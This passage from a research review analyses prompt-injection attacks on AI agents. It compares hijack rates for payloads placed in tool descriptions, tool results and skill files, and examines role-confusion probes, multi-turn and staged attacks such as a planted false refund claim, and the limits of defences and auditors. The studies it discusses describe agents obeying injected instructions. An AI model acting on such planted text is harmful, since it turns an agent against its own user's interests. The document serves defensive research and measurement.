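Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4 clearly reverse GPT-4.1's pattern, as they are hijacked more often through tool descriptions than through tool results. Mistral Small and Ministral-3B differ in the same direction, but the difference is small enough that it could be chance. GPT-5.4 resisted all 403 attacks through tool results, so a benchmark that used only tool results would rank it the safest of the 13 models, but it ranks sixth against attacks through descriptions.

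When the payload moved, 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models (44.9%) changed order. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about 39 pairs, so a model's rank on one test is almost no use for predicting its rank on the other. A model's own results in other settings are more useful. With results from three settings, Sakib and colleagues correctly predicted which placement would be more dangerous in the fourth 76.9% of the time, with a 95% interval of roughly 60% to 92%. Results for models from other companies did not help predict which placement was more dangerous for a given model, and the more dangerous placement differed even between OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4.

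The two placements differ in exposure because an agent reads the payload in a tool result only if it calls that tool. The study doesn't report how often agents did so. Unread payloads can only lower the hijacking rate for tool results, so they can't explain why GPT-4.1 and seven other models were more vulnerable to that placement. They could explain part of the opposite result for Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4. They are probably not the main cause for GPT-5.4, because Guo and colleagues found that this model obeyed only 0.3% of the payloads it had read in tasks built from AgentDojo.

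The payload's wording may also suit tool descriptions better than tool results, because it presented the attacker's goal as something the tool itself required, which is more natural in a description. Sakib and colleagues tested shorter versions of the wording on models that were vulnerable through descriptions. The full version succeeded in 42% of runs, versions with one part missing in 47–58%, and the bare instruction in 22%, so the weakness doesn't depend on a single phrase. But they tested these versions only in descriptions, so a different wording might still change how the two placements compare.

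A small replication outside AgentDojo used four simple scenarios, each repeated five times. Gemini-3-Flash again obeyed injected instructions only in tool descriptions (100%, against 0% in tool results), and GPT-4.1 again obeyed them more often in tool results (100%, against 50% in descriptions). Llama-3.3-70B reversed its earlier pattern, with 25% in results and 75% in descriptions. One unusual scenario out of four can move a rate by 25 points, but the reversal suggests that the channel where a model is more vulnerable can depend on the task.

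### Which defences covered descriptions?

Sakib and colleagues also tested three defences that come with AgentDojo on three models in the banking setting. The last column gives the share of user tasks the agent completed when there was no attack.

| Defence | ASR through results | ASR through descriptions | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeating the user's request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
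| Marking tool results with delimiters | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Filtering the tools | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.1% |

Repeating the request gave some protection against payloads in tool results but none against payloads in tool descriptions. Delimiters did little against either, and could hardly have helped with descriptions because they mark only the text that tools return. The filter stopped every attack by withholding tool descriptions from the agent, but it also cut the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed by more than half.

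The three models are not typical of the 13. Without a defence, they were nearly three times as vulnerable through descriptions as through results, while the averages for all 13 models in the banking setting were almost equal (36.4% and 38.7%). The test therefore shows that a defence can miss descriptions entirely, but it doesn't show how much risk this would leave for a model such as GPT-4.1, which rarely obeyed instructions in descriptions.

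### A description the agent can't do without

The 29% for GPT-5.4 is low compared with Guo and colleagues' results for payloads in a tool description in their coding tasks. GPT-5.4 followed the description in 67–100% of exposed runs for six of the seven attacker goals. It had never followed payloads in the README for three of those six. One of the three, a scholarship function that favours certain applicants, succeeded every time when the payload was in the description.

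Guo and colleagues also put the payload at the end of the user's request, where it succeeded in 66–100% of runs for the same six goals. GPT-5.4 therefore followed the payload about as often in the tool description as in the user's request. The researchers treat both placements as reference points, not as part of the agent's environment, because they assume the attacker can edit documents but not the user's request.

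The two studies' results for GPT-5.4 may differ for several reasons. Guo and colleagues put the payload in the description of the tool that runs commands. A coding agent needs that tool at almost every step and could use it to carry out most of the attacker's goals. In AgentDojo, the agent chooses among many tools, and an office task may hardly involve the one with the payload. The payload's wording and the attacker's goals also differ between the studies. The difference in results is unlikely to come from the agent not seeing the payload, since the description is in its context in both studies. Moving one payload between the descriptions of an essential tool and a rarely used one would show how much the choice of tool affects the results.

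### Skill files

Unlike web pages, tool descriptions are meant to direct the agent and are in its context before it calls any tool. Skill files can help separate the effects of these two differences, because they are also meant to direct the agent but often reach it as ordinary tool results.

In the DeepSeek Harness assessment by Ying and colleagues, payloads in skills hijacked the agent in 14.3% of runs (65 of 455) when the skill was plain text and 16.0% (73 of 455) when it was a real file. Skills had the highest success rate of the 16 channels as text and the second highest, behind hidden Unicode, as files. The 14 channels other than skills and hidden Unicode averaged 4.8% as text and 4.1% as files, so payloads in skills succeeded about three to four times as often.

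Even if every run with a text-only goal succeeded, at least 26 of the 65 successes and 34 of the 73 involved an action.

If the rates reflect the kind of text, a channel is more dangerous when its text is meant to direct the agent, even if that text isn't at the front of the context. The evidence for this is indirect, because the rates cover all runs, not just those in which the agent saw the injected text. Some of the difference could therefore come from how reliably the agent loaded each source. A request that sends an agent to a skill also gives it a reason to follow the skill's instructions, much as the to-do list did in *LivePI*. Ying and colleagues recommend that organisations treat skills more like code, with a known origin, a review of each version and limits on what a skill may do.

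### How a model might represent the source of text

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer who is speaking largely from how text is written, and that this inference can override the role markers in the input. A model would then give a planted command some of the user's authority if it reads like a user's request, even inside a tool result.

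They tested this with probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from the numbers a model computes internally for each token. To train them, they took ordinary web text and wrapped the same passages in the markers for each of five roles: system, user, the model's own reasoning, its reply and tool output. Since only the markers varied, a probe could not learn to recognise a role by its typical style. For a token *t* with internal state *h*ₜ, they define

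Userness(*t*) = P(user | *h*ₜ)

which is the probability the probe gives to the user role.

Ye and colleagues then put the users' messages from 200 real conversations inside tool markers. In four open models, Userness stayed at 76–88% and the probability of the tool role never passed 20%. Userness should have fallen to nearly zero if the markers alone determined it.

Another experiment linked Userness to hijacking. An agent had to summarise a web page containing a command to send out a secret file. The researchers kept the command the same but surrounded it with 212 different framings, some of which attributed it to a particular role, and measured the Userness of the command alone. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded in 2% of runs in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest. The relationship remained after they controlled for the role that the framing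 claimed.

This is strong evidence that Userness predicts obedience, but weaker evidence that Userness causes it. The framings also differed in wording, and a persuasive framing could raise both Userness and obedience. Ye and colleagues come closer to a causal test with injected text that imitates the model's own reasoning. When they rewrote the text to keep the argument but remove the style, the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%. However, the text was in a user's message to a chatbot, not in a document retrieved by an agent.

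### A readable signal may not control behaviour

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Readable Before Actionable* that a probe may be able to read from a model's internal state whether a passage is an instruction or data, but changing that signal may not change what the model does.

One study tested whether a probe could tell instructions from data, using 1,440 prompts in which the same command was sometimes the user's request and sometimes part of a text to summarise. Quotation marks appeared equally often in both cases. In the strictest test, the study trained the probe on prompts where formatting went with one role and tested it on prompts where formatting went with the other. The probe still scored 0.92 for both Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier that saw only features such as length, punctuation and formatting scored 0.51.

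To test whether the signal affects behaviour, Yu and colleagues computed a direction in the model's internal state, the difference between its average states for instructions (μ_instruction) and for data (μ_data), scaled to length 1:

**d** = (μ_instruction − μ_data) ÷ ‖μ_instruction − μ_data‖

They paired requests that needed a weather service with requests that needed a calculator, and copied only the part of the state along **d** from one to the other. In Qwen's layers 8 to 16, this never changed which tool the model chose. In layers 18 to 22, it changed the choice in 82–98% of cases, compared with 4–7% when they copied everything except that part.

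Both requests came from the user, so a signal that carried only role should have been nearly the same in each. Copying it still changed the choice of tool, which suggests that by layer 18 the direction also carries information about the task. Yu and colleagues say that the test measures sensitivity to the direction and does not isolate role.

Their test on attacked agents bears more directly on injection. In 240 runs from AgentDojo's Slack setting, Qwen was hijacked 34.6% of the time with no edit. Reducing the signal along the role direction barely changed that rate. Editing along a direction computed from earlier Slack runs, as the difference between hijacked and resisted ones, lowered it to 21.2%. Llama's results were similar: 32.5% with no edit, 31.6% with the role direction and 19.5% with the direction from its own Slack runs. Although a probe could read the role signal well, reducing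 that signal did little to prevent hijacking.

Directions that worked in one channel mostly failed in others. A direction computed from simple tool outputs cut the attack success rate in that channel from 85.2% to 15.4%, but had almost no effect on Slack attacks or attacks through stored memory. Yet removing the part of the model's internal state that identified the channel lowered a probe's score for detecting the role only from 0.97 to 0.96. The channels also differed in their tasks and attacks, so the failure to transfer can't be attributed to the channel alone. The study did not include tool descriptions.

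### Do role signals explain the channel differences?

Role confusion fits the high rates for skill files and for GPT-5.4's tool descriptions, if a model registers text there as closer to an instruction than to data. But models don't seem to judge text only by how it reads, because Sakib and colleagues used an identical payload in both placements, and against Gemini-3-Flash it succeeded in 9% of runs in one and 75% in the other. Only gpt-oss-20b appears in both their study and the one by Ye and colleagues. Its gap between placements was moderate, at 42% through tool results and 31% through tool descriptions.

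Ye and colleagues also allow for cues other than style. They found that the later text appears in the input, the less it registers as system text, even when system markers are added. A tool description usually comes early, so it might carry more authority than a tool result. That would fit Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4, but not the eight models that were more vulnerable through tool results. To explain both patterns, role confusion would need to predict which models will show which, and it doesn't yet do so.

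The GPT-5.4 results also cast some doubt on another conclusion of Ye and colleagues, that models resist injections by recognising familiar attacks and not by recognising where text comes from. GPT-5.4 resisted the payload in every run when it appeared in tool results, but obeyed the same words in 18–41% of runs, depending on the setting, when they appeared in tool descriptions. If it usually read the tool results, it can't have resisted only because it recognised the wording. Its training may have taught it to distrust tool results in particular, which would leave descriptions less protected. Ye and colleagues probed only open models, so GPT-5.4 may differ from those they studied.

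Emails, web pages and ordinary files all normally reach the model as tool results, so the markers can't explain the differences between them. When the payload's wording is fixed, its style can't explain them either, which leaves the surrounding text. The 212 framings changed how user-like a fixed command appeared, and a README might do the same for a sentence planted in it. This would give the trust region hypothesis a mechanism, but none of these studies measured the Userness of the same payload in both a README and a data file.

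Even if Userness were higher in the README than in the data file, Yu and colleagues' findings mean the difference might be readable from the model's internal states without affecting what the agent does. An experimenter would also have to lower Userness in the README to its level in the data file and see whether the hijack rate fell. Outside researchers can't do this with GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 or Gemini-3-Flash because they lack access to those models' internal states. An open model such as gpt-oss-20b would be a practical place to start.

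## Longer tasks, longer contexts and repeated injections

An agent that works for an hour takes more steps, holds more text and reads more outside sources than one that answers a quick question. Whether that makes it easier to hijack depends on which of these grows, because "longer" can refer to three different quantities:

- **Task length** is the number of steps the user's task requires, counted in a run without a payload.
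- **Context length** is the number of tokens in the context when the agent reads the payload.
- **The number of exposures** is how many times the agent reads attacker text during one run.

The Lisbon trip example can be extended in each of these ways separately. In the table, the payload is on the hotel's web page, and the document sizes are the ones given earlier.

| Version of the trip | Steps | Document tokens in context once the agent has read the page | Exposures |
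|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 2,800 | 1 |
| Four errands added after the message | 9 | 2,800 | 1 |
| A 10,000-token history attached to the host's email | 5 | 12,800 | 1 |
| The payload also placed in the travel rules | 5 | 2,800 | 2 |
| Ten more 300-token emails to read before the page | 15 | 5,800 | 1, or more if the emails carry payloads |

The last version is the most realistic, and it changes at least two of the three quantities at once. A cap on the agent's turns, which Rashidi varied, is a separate matter because it limits how many turns the agent may take, not how many the task requires.

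### Longer coding tasks

Guo and colleagues tested the effect of task length by grouping coding tasks by how many Terminal-Bench exercises each contained. They used the same seven attacker goals in every group and put one payload in each run. The model was apparently GPT-5.4, which they used in a related test on the same tasks.

| Group | Exercises per task | Number of tasks | Conditional ASR | 95% interval |
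|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | 12 | 23.8% | 20.7–27.2% |
| Middle | 2–3 | 10 | 12.2% | 10.5–14.1% |
| Long | 4–5 | 10 | 10.7% | 9.3–12.1% |

The agent obeyed payloads about twice as often in short tasks as in medium or long ones, which hardly differed from each other. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that wide, and neither can missed exposure, since the rates count only runs in which the agent encountered the payload.

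Payloads succeeded less often in the longer tasks, even though an agent that reads the README at the start of a five-exercise task has far more actions left than one with a single exercise to do. This is some evidence against the idea that a long task is dangerous because it gives the agent more time to obey.

But the groups contain different tasks and different mixes of files, so the experiment doesn't isolate length. Each project has one README and one TODO file, however many exercises it holds, while every added exercise brings its own code and data files. GPT-5.4 was easier to hijack through the README and TODO files, so adding exercises should lower the average hijack rate even if length has no effect.

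The published figures allow a rough estimate of this effect. The coding testbed lists 17 code and data files for 12 exercises, or about 1.4 per exercise. If the agent obeyed payloads at the average rate for each kind of file (26% for the README, 18% for the TODO file, 10% for data files and 6% for code files) regardless of task length, and every file counted equally, the expected averages would be 16.2% for short tasks, 13.2% for medium ones and 11.5% for long ones. The mix of files alone would then account for the whole observed drop from medium to long tasks, and about 5 of the 13 percentage points between short and long tasks.

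The mix doesn't explain why the short tasks reached 23.8%, so the jump between single exercises and combined ones remains unexplained. The user's request also changes at that point. The combined tasks open with the user advising the agent to skim the documentation, then telling it to finish every exercise. If the single exercises lacked this opening, the two kinds of task differed in what the user asked for as well as in length. A combined request also contains the full text of several exercises, so the agent has more user instructions to weigh against the payload.

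A cleaner test would keep the exercise, files and request the same and vary only the amount of work. Adding the four errands after the message in the Lisbon trip comes fairly close to this. The agent reads the same page at the same step with the same documents in its context, but the user's request has to change to mention the errands.

### More text around the same payload

LongPIBench, the long-document benchmark described earlier, includes a controlled test of context length. Liu and colleagues asked a model to review a research paper containing an injected instruction to rate it highly. They kept the paper, attack and model the same, and supplied the abstract alone, the abstract with two randomly chosen sections, or the full paper. They adjusted the instructions slightly so that the model would judge only the sections it had. An attack counted as successful if the model gave a rating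 of 8 or 9 out of 9.

The table gives the attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B with no defence and with each of two defences. PromptLocate tries to find the injected passage so that the system can delete it before the model reads the document. Meta-SecAlign 8B is a version of the same Llama model trained to resist injections.

| Text supplied | No defence | PromptLocate | Meta-SecAlign 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
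| Abstract | 92% | 13% | 0% |
| Abstract and two sections | 93% | 19% | 2% |
| Full paper | 98% | 45% | 78% |

Both defences worked well on an abstract and much less well on a full paper. For Meta-SecAlign, nearly all of the decline in effectiveness came between the partial paper and the full one.

The exact size of the increase is uncertain because the full-paper row seems to have been calculated differently. Its figures match the averages over all four LongPIBench tasks, which include CVs, emails and code. For paper review alone, the benchmark's main results are 100% with no defence, 56% with PromptLocate and 100% with Meta-SecAlign. Using those figures would make the rise even steeper. Some of Meta-SecAlign's 100% doesn't come from the attack, since the model also gave a high rating to 15% of full papers with no payload.

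Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations and say that their results can't separate them. The added text may dilute the signal that a defence relies on, or it may shift the payload and the trusted instruction to positions where their relative influence is different. PromptLocate probably fails at finding the injected passage, because the detector that runs before it flagged every full paper, with or without a payload.

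The undefended model's results provide little evidence about the effect of context length, because the attack already succeeded 92% of the time on the abstract, leaving almost no room for an increase. Testing whether extra text makes an undefended model more likely to follow injected instructions would require a weaker attack or a more resistant model.

GPT-5.6 is more resistant, and LongPIBench includes it, but not in the length test. Averaged over the four kinds of long document, GPT-5.6 produced the attacker's desired result in 61% of cases under the benchmark's strongest hand-written attack, compared with 8% under no attack. Guo and colleagues found that an agent using the same model obeyed fewer than 1% of the payloads it read in each of their testbeds. This gap can't be attributed to long contexts, because the attacks differ and a LongPIBench payload only has to sway a judgement, not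 produce an extra action.

Liu and colleagues note that LongPIBench tests documents rather than agents, and that injections may behave differently in agents because an instruction can spread from one step to another or take effect later. LongPIBench also lengthens the document that holds the payload, as if the hotel's page in the Lisbon example ran to forty pages. If the agent instead reads a short page after a long history of emails, the extra text belongs to other sources, and a defence that checks each tool result separately still has only a short page to check. The result is therefore a good reason to test agent defences on long documents, but a weaker reason to expect them to fail late in a long run.

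### More turns for the attacker

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) is a benchmark that addresses the third quantity, the number of exposures. It contains 644 attacks that unfold over several turns in 28 simulated environments. The user is the attacker in two of the five attack types, and the other three work through text that the agent reads.

The type they call task injection is closest to an ordinary injection. It splits the attacker's goal into separate tool calls and places text in successive tool results. Each piece of text leads the agent from what it is doing to the next of these calls. An LLM writes the text during the run and revises it based on how the agent responds.

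More turns made the attack much more successful. Against GPT-4o, the attack success rate rose from zero with no attack turns to about 80% with a maximum of five. Against Qwen-3, an open model, it reached about 90% by the third turn and then levelled off. The researchers separately varied how many times the attacking system could revise its text. Extra revisions raised the success rate more gradually, and the researchers conclude that the number of turns matters more.

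The success rate rises with the number of turns partly because of how it is measured. The rate for a maximum of five turns includes every attack that succeeded by the fifth turn, even those that succeeded on the first, so apart from random variation it can't fall as the maximum increases. An attack in several parts also can't finish until all of them have been delivered, so some of the increase from one turn to three comes from attacks being completed rather than from the agent's resistance weakening. Turns also aren't directly comparable to rounds of revision, because a turn adds text to the run, while a revision only rewrites existing text.

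The levelling-off on Qwen-3 is more informative. If each turn had the same chance of success, a rate of 90% after three turns would imply about 54% per turn and about 98% after five. Jiang and colleagues report 93.1% after five. The 90% is approximate and the difference is small, but it suggests that in a few cases the attack fails however often the attacker tries.

These conditions also favour the attacker, because the attacking system can watch the agent and change what it reads next several times in one run. The results therefore describe the risk from an attacker who controls a series of sources, such as a website that the agent browses page by page, rather than from someone who writes a single hotel review.

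Jiang and colleagues conclude that defences made for single injections often don't carry over to these longer attacks. Their results support this for one of the two defences they tried against task injection. Repeating the user's request at every round lowered the ASR on GPT-4o only from 79.9% to 66.7%, and on Qwen-3 the ASR was slightly higher with the defence than without it. The other defence, a classifier based on the small language model DeBERTa, screened tool results for malicious instructions and cut the ASR to 12.7% on GPT-4o and 6.9% on Qwen-3.

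In LongPIBench, a detector also based on DeBERTa missed every attack in all four kinds of document. Length may be the reason, but the two benchmarks also word their attacks differently, and a classifier may recognise one style and not the other. Running the same detector on AgentLAB's payloads inside long tool results would test whether length is the reason.

### One injection that works through several steps

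An attack can also unfold over time without the attacker adding text during the run, as happens in *AgentLAB*. *Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) fixes all the planted text before the run starts and confines it to one type of source, such as a tool's output or the agent's memory. It calls such an attack staged if the effect passes through at least two linked steps of the agent's work while the agent carries on with the user's task. In this reference, a staged injection is instead one that spreads its goal over several pieces of text. Some of the paper's attacks fit both definitions, because the text can appear at several places within its source.

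In one of their examples, an agent reconciles a shop's refunds. One tool result includes a false claim that an earlier refund never arrived. The agent checks the order, amount and payee against genuine records, accepts the claim and issues another refund, for $3,612.59. It then lists that payment in an otherwise complete report, so a user who checked only whether the job was done would see nothing wrong.

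Liu, Han and colleagues tested such attacks on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 and on Codex with GPT-5.5. The tests produced 479 confirmed attacks in eight kinds of work, including code review, finance and email.

| Linked steps in the attack | Attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 62 | 12.9% |
| Three | 237 | 49.5% |
| Four or more | 180 | 37.6% |

These figures show that an injection can work through three or more steps on two commercial coding agents, but not how often this happens. The researchers kept only attacks that had succeeded in at least two steps, and used the number of steps as one criterion for choosing among them. They also discarded runs in which the agent abandoned the user's task.

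Before this selection, the attack reached its target in 505 of 834 runs on Claude Code (61%) and 765 of 1,236 on Codex (62%). These figures look more like a success rate than the selected records do, but the researchers rightly warn against reading their raw yields as success rates. The system designed each attack around a record of the agent doing the same task, used failures to design the next attempt, and stopped once it succeeded. The two agents also had different numbers of attempts.

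The study's main purpose was to test an auditor, a separate model-based check that reviews each consequential action just before it happens. It receives the task and the run so far, and passes or blocks the action. The researchers labelled 3,112 consequential actions from the attacked runs and from matching runs without an attack. Of these, 1,140 advanced an attack, about 2.4 per attacked run.

With Claude Sonnet 5 as its model, the auditor blocked 86% of the actions that advanced an attack. It wrongly blocked 6.0% of the other actions in the Claude Code runs and 7.7% in the Codex runs. The best competing auditor using the same model blocked 44–47% of the attack actions and wrongly blocked 16–33% of the others. The new auditor's results depend on its model. With GPT-5.5, it blocked 89% of the attack actions in the Claude Code runs but wrongly blocked 22% of the others, and in the Codex runs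 it blocked only 68% of the attack actions.

The researchers also replayed each attacked run to see where the auditor would first have stepped in. With Claude Sonnet 5, the auditor's first block fell on an action that advanced the attack in 87.5% of the Claude Code runs and 88.7% of the Codex runs. On Codex, 84% of the attacked runs would have stopped at the earliest such action, so blocking later actions added only about five percentage points. Because the runs were recorded, the study doesn't measure whether a live agent would respond to a block by trying another route. It also doesn't test attacks written to fool the auditor, which reads the attacker's text too.

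### Risk per injection and risk per run

Guo and colleagues measured the risk per injection and found that a payload was less likely to work in a longer coding task. Jiang and colleagues found that attacks with more turns were more likely to work, but they measured the risk per run, so the two results are compatible.

Suppose each exposure has the same chance *p* of hijacking the agent, independently of the others, and the agent meets attacker text *n* times in a run. Then

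P(at least one hijack) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each injection has a *p* = 5% chance of working and the agent meets ten of them, the risk per run is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If a task twice as long exposes the agent to twenty injections but halves the chance that each one works, the risk per run is 1 − 0.975²⁰, which is also about 40%.

When *p* is small, the risk per run depends almost entirely on *n* × *p*. It rises with length if the number of exposures (*n*) grows faster than the risk of each exposure (*p*) falls. Otherwise it stays level or drops.

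The coding results give a rough example. Judging from the widths of the confidence intervals, the agent read a payload in about three different files per short task and nine per long one, over separate runs with one payload each. If an attacker had put the payload in all of those files at once, the risk that at least one payload works would be 56% for a short task (three exposures at 23.8% each) and 64% for a long one (nine at 10.7% each). The long tasks would then be slightly riskier, although each payload in them is less than half as likely to work.

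A longer task increases the number of exposures when the extra steps take the agent to more places where outsiders can write, as when it compares twenty hotels by their reviews. But if one guest has planted one payload on one hotel's page, ten extra emails from trustworthy colleagues don't add an exposure, so the lower risk per injection also means a lower risk per run. Guo and colleagues' experiment matches the second case.

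Defences accumulate errors in the same way. An auditor that wrongly blocks 6% of harmless actions would interrupt about 79% of harmless runs if each run contained 25 consequential actions and the errors were independent. Runs without an attack in *Blocking at the Boundary* contained only about three each. Detectors that split a long document into segments and raise an alarm if any segment looks suspicious have a similar problem. In LongPIBench, smaller segments led to fewer missed attacks but many more false alarms, as the formula predicts when a document has more segments that can each trigger a false alarm.

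A check that never erred on the actions it covers would accumulate no risk, since 1 − (1 − 0)ⁿ is zero for any *n*. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, aim for this with a program that checks where the sensitive values in each tool call, such as the recipient of a payment, came from. They report that AgentLAB's long attacks fail against it. But in another benchmark, the check lowered the share of ordinary tasks that an agent on GPT-4o-mini completed from 46.7% to 36.7%.

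### Are the exposures independent?

The formula assumes that one failed injection says nothing about the next. An exact version doesn't need that assumption. Let *h*ᵢ be the chance that the *i*-th exposure hijacks the agent, given that all the earlier ones failed. Then

P(at least one hijack) = 1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *h*ₙ)

If the risks are independent and equal, every *h*ᵢ equals *p*. There are good reasons to expect *h*ᵢ to fall during a run, and others to expect it to rise.

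The chance that a copy of a payload succeeds after all earlier copies have failed, *h*ᵢ, falls with repeated exposure if some combinations of model, attack and goal never work. An agent that has resisted nine copies probably resists that payload in general, so the tenth copy is less likely than average to succeed. In the extreme case, a 5% average success rate means that 5% of combinations always work and the rest never do. Ten exposures to the same payload then carry a 5% risk of hijacking, rather than the 40% expected if exposures were independent. If instead half of the combinations have a 10% chance each time and the other half have none, the average is still 5%, but the risk after ten exposures is about 33%. An agent that recognises the first payload as an attack may also become more suspicious of later ones, which would lower *h*ᵢ further.

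The risk rises if the injections build on one another. In an attack that Jiang and colleagues call objective drifting, product descriptions and search results each push a shopping agent slightly away from the user's aim, for example from the cheapest product towards a certain brand. No single piece looks harmful, but together they can change what the agent buys. The attack succeeded in 79.2% of cases on GPT-4o and 5.3% on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. If each piece makes the next more effective, the risk after ten exposures is hard to predict from the risk after one.

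Dependence between exposures can change the result only within limits. If each of ten exposures has a 5% chance of success overall, the risk of at least one hijack must be between 5%, the risk from one exposure alone, and 50%, the sum of all ten. The 40% from the independence formula is therefore near the top of the possible range. The risk could exceed 50% only if later exposures had more than a 5% chance, as they would in an attack that builds up.

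Guo and colleagues' coding results show that averaging rates across attacker goals before calculating the risk of a long task can overstate that risk. Suppose the payload is in nine files (the README, the TODO file, three code files and four data files). The average rate over these files and all seven goals is about 11.4%, and nine independent exposures at that rate give a 66% risk. But the attacker has only one goal in a given run, and the rates vary widely between goals. Applying the formula to each goal separately gives a risk of over 98% for two goals, between 13% and 43% for three, and zero for the other two, which averages about 41%. The earlier estimates of 56% and 64% are probably too high for the same reason.

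In CAISI's tests, making 25 attempts in separate runs raised the average success rate only from 57% to 80%. If the attempts had been independent, at least one would have succeeded in practically every case.

Another comparison comes from *AgentLAB*, in which Jiang and colleagues ran task injection, with up to five turns, alongside a standard single injection. The last column is a calculated estimate of the rate expected from five independent tries of the single injection.

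| Model | Single injection | Attack over up to five turns | Five independent single injections, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 81.9% | 93.1% | over 99.9% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% | 99.3% |
| Llama-3.1 | 50.7% | 86.8% | 97.1% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% | 10.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Four models were hijacked less often than the calculation predicts. The clearest case is Gemini-3-Flash, where five turns raised the hijack rate by only two percentage points. GPT-5.1 was hijacked more often than predicted. Its rate rose from 2.1% to 21.5%, about twice the calculated figure. The rates are consistent with 144 cases per model, so this is a rise from 3 hijacks to 31, which is too large to be due to chance.

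The comparison doesn't cleanly measure dependence between attempts. The single injection is a well-known template from AgentDojo, which a newer model may have learned to resist, while the longer attack uses fresh text that adapts to the agent. GPT-5.1's increase may therefore come from the wording rather than the number of turns. The five turns are also parts of one attack, not five complete attempts. The table does rule out a simple rule for converting a single-injection score into a risk for a long run, since the calculated risk is too high for some models and too low for another.

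The Lisbon trip could be used to test this directly. An experimenter would put one payload in each of the four sources in turn, record how often it worked, and then put it in all four at once. If the payload works 5% of the time in each source alone and the four chances are independent, it should work 18.5% of the time with all four together. A rate near 5% would mean that the same runs succeed or fail wherever the payload is, and a rate well above 20%, the sum of the four rates, would mean that repetition itself makes the agent more likely to obey. The experimenter could then use four differently worded payloads with the same goal to test whether varied wording helps an attacker more than exact copies.

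## How long an injected instruction keeps its influence

An injection that the agent reads only once can have more than one chance to work. After the Lisbon agent opens the hotel's page, the planted sentence stays in its context for the rest of the run. If the agent keeps notes for future trips, some version of the sentence may end up in them. So the agent could ignore the sentence at first and still obey it two steps later, or on another trip next month.

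### Fading, persistence and compounding

Let *r*ₘ be the chance that the agent acts on the payload *m* steps after reading it, given that it hasn't done so before. The payload's influence fades if *r*ₘ falls towards the rate at which the agent would take the same action with no payload. It persists if *r*ₘ is still above that rate many steps later. It compounds if *r*ₘ rises because the agent has repeated the instruction in its own text, such as a plan or summary.

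The rate *r*ₘ can fall even if the injected instruction's influence doesn't fade. As with repeated injections, susceptible runs tend to obey early, so the runs that remain are mostly resistant.

A better test would copy a run several steps after exposure, delete the payload from one copy and resume both copies many times. If the agent obeys more often in the copy that still contains the payload, the original text is still influencing it. If the agent also obeys more often in the copy without the payload than in runs that never had one, something it wrote after exposure must be carrying the instruction.

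Influence on a later session works differently, because the agent usually starts that session with a fresh context. The instruction has to come back through stored memory:

P(later hijack) = P(saved) × P(returns to the context | saved) × P(obeyed | returns)

An instruction planted in one session can affect a later task, such as planning next month's trip to Porto, only if the agent saved it as a note, loads the note and then follows it. A decline in the instruction's influence over several sessions could come from any of these three steps. For example, the agent might be just as likely to follow the note once it is loaded, but no longer load it.

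### Replaying a run from the moment of exposure

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, measured when the outcome of an attack becomes settled. They used AgentDojo tasks and proceeded as follows:

1. They recorded runs of an agent and found the first step at which its context contained the payload.
2. They replayed the recorded tool calls up to that step and checked that the rebuilt prompt matched the original exactly.
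3. They let the agent continue from there four or eight times, each time to the end of the task, and recorded whether it obeyed.
4. They compared how much the outcome varied between starting points with how much it varied among runs from the same starting point.
5. For agents that reason in writing before they act, they also cut the reasoning partway through, kept the first part and sampled four new continuations.

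If *p*(*s*) is the share of runs from starting point *s* in which the agent obeys, and *ȳ* is the share over all runs, the part of the outcome that is fixed when the agent reads the payload is

*V* = variance of *p*(*s*) ÷ *ȳ*(1 − *ȳ*)

*V* is 1 if each starting point either always leads to a hijack or never does, and 0 if all starting points lead to one equally often. If half of the starting points lead to a hijack 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, *V* is 0.64.

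The main tests used Qwen3-8B, a small open model that can run with or without written reasoning. Over 518 starting points, *V* was 0.91 without reasoning and 0.62 with it. Without reasoning, the context at the moment of reading almost determined whether the agent would obey, whereas reasoning made the outcome depend much more on what the agent wrote next. Changing only the sampling settings barely changed *V*, so more random output does not explain the drop.

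The agent decided gradually whether to obey the injected instruction. In the banking tasks, 66% of the variation in outcomes was fixed when the agent read the instruction. That share rose to 78% once the agent had written 30% of its reasoning, 84% at the halfway point and 87% at 70%. The last three figures come from only 33 starting points, the ones from which some runs obeyed and others did not.

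Other models were less settled at the moment of reading. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a *V* of 0.52 without reasoning and 0.39 with it, while the very small SmolLM3-3B had a *V* of 0.25 either way. The effect of reasoning also depended on the attack. For Qwen3-8B, reasoning lowered *V* much less when the payload openly told the agent to drop its instructions (from 0.94 to 0.88 in banking) than when it posed as the user (from 0.91 to 0.66). Jia and colleagues suggest that an agent has more to weigh up when both requests seem to come from its user, but they didn't test this directly.

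Whether an agent is hijacked can be settled before it takes the attacker's action. Without reasoning, 29% of the hijacked banking runs and 66% of the hijacked Slack runs included that action in the same step in which the agent read the payload. From the replayed starting points, the agent obeyed in 60% of banking runs and 78% of Slack runs. These figures imply that when the agent did not act on the payload at once, it still obeyed later in roughly half of the runs.

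The delays were probably short. When the researchers resampled from partial reasoning, they followed banking runs for only one turn after the exposure step and Slack runs for three. *V* was so high without reasoning that most of the late hijacks were already likely when the agent read the payload. In these cases, the agent seems more likely to have obeyed late than to have resisted and then given in.

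### Turns between reading and deviating

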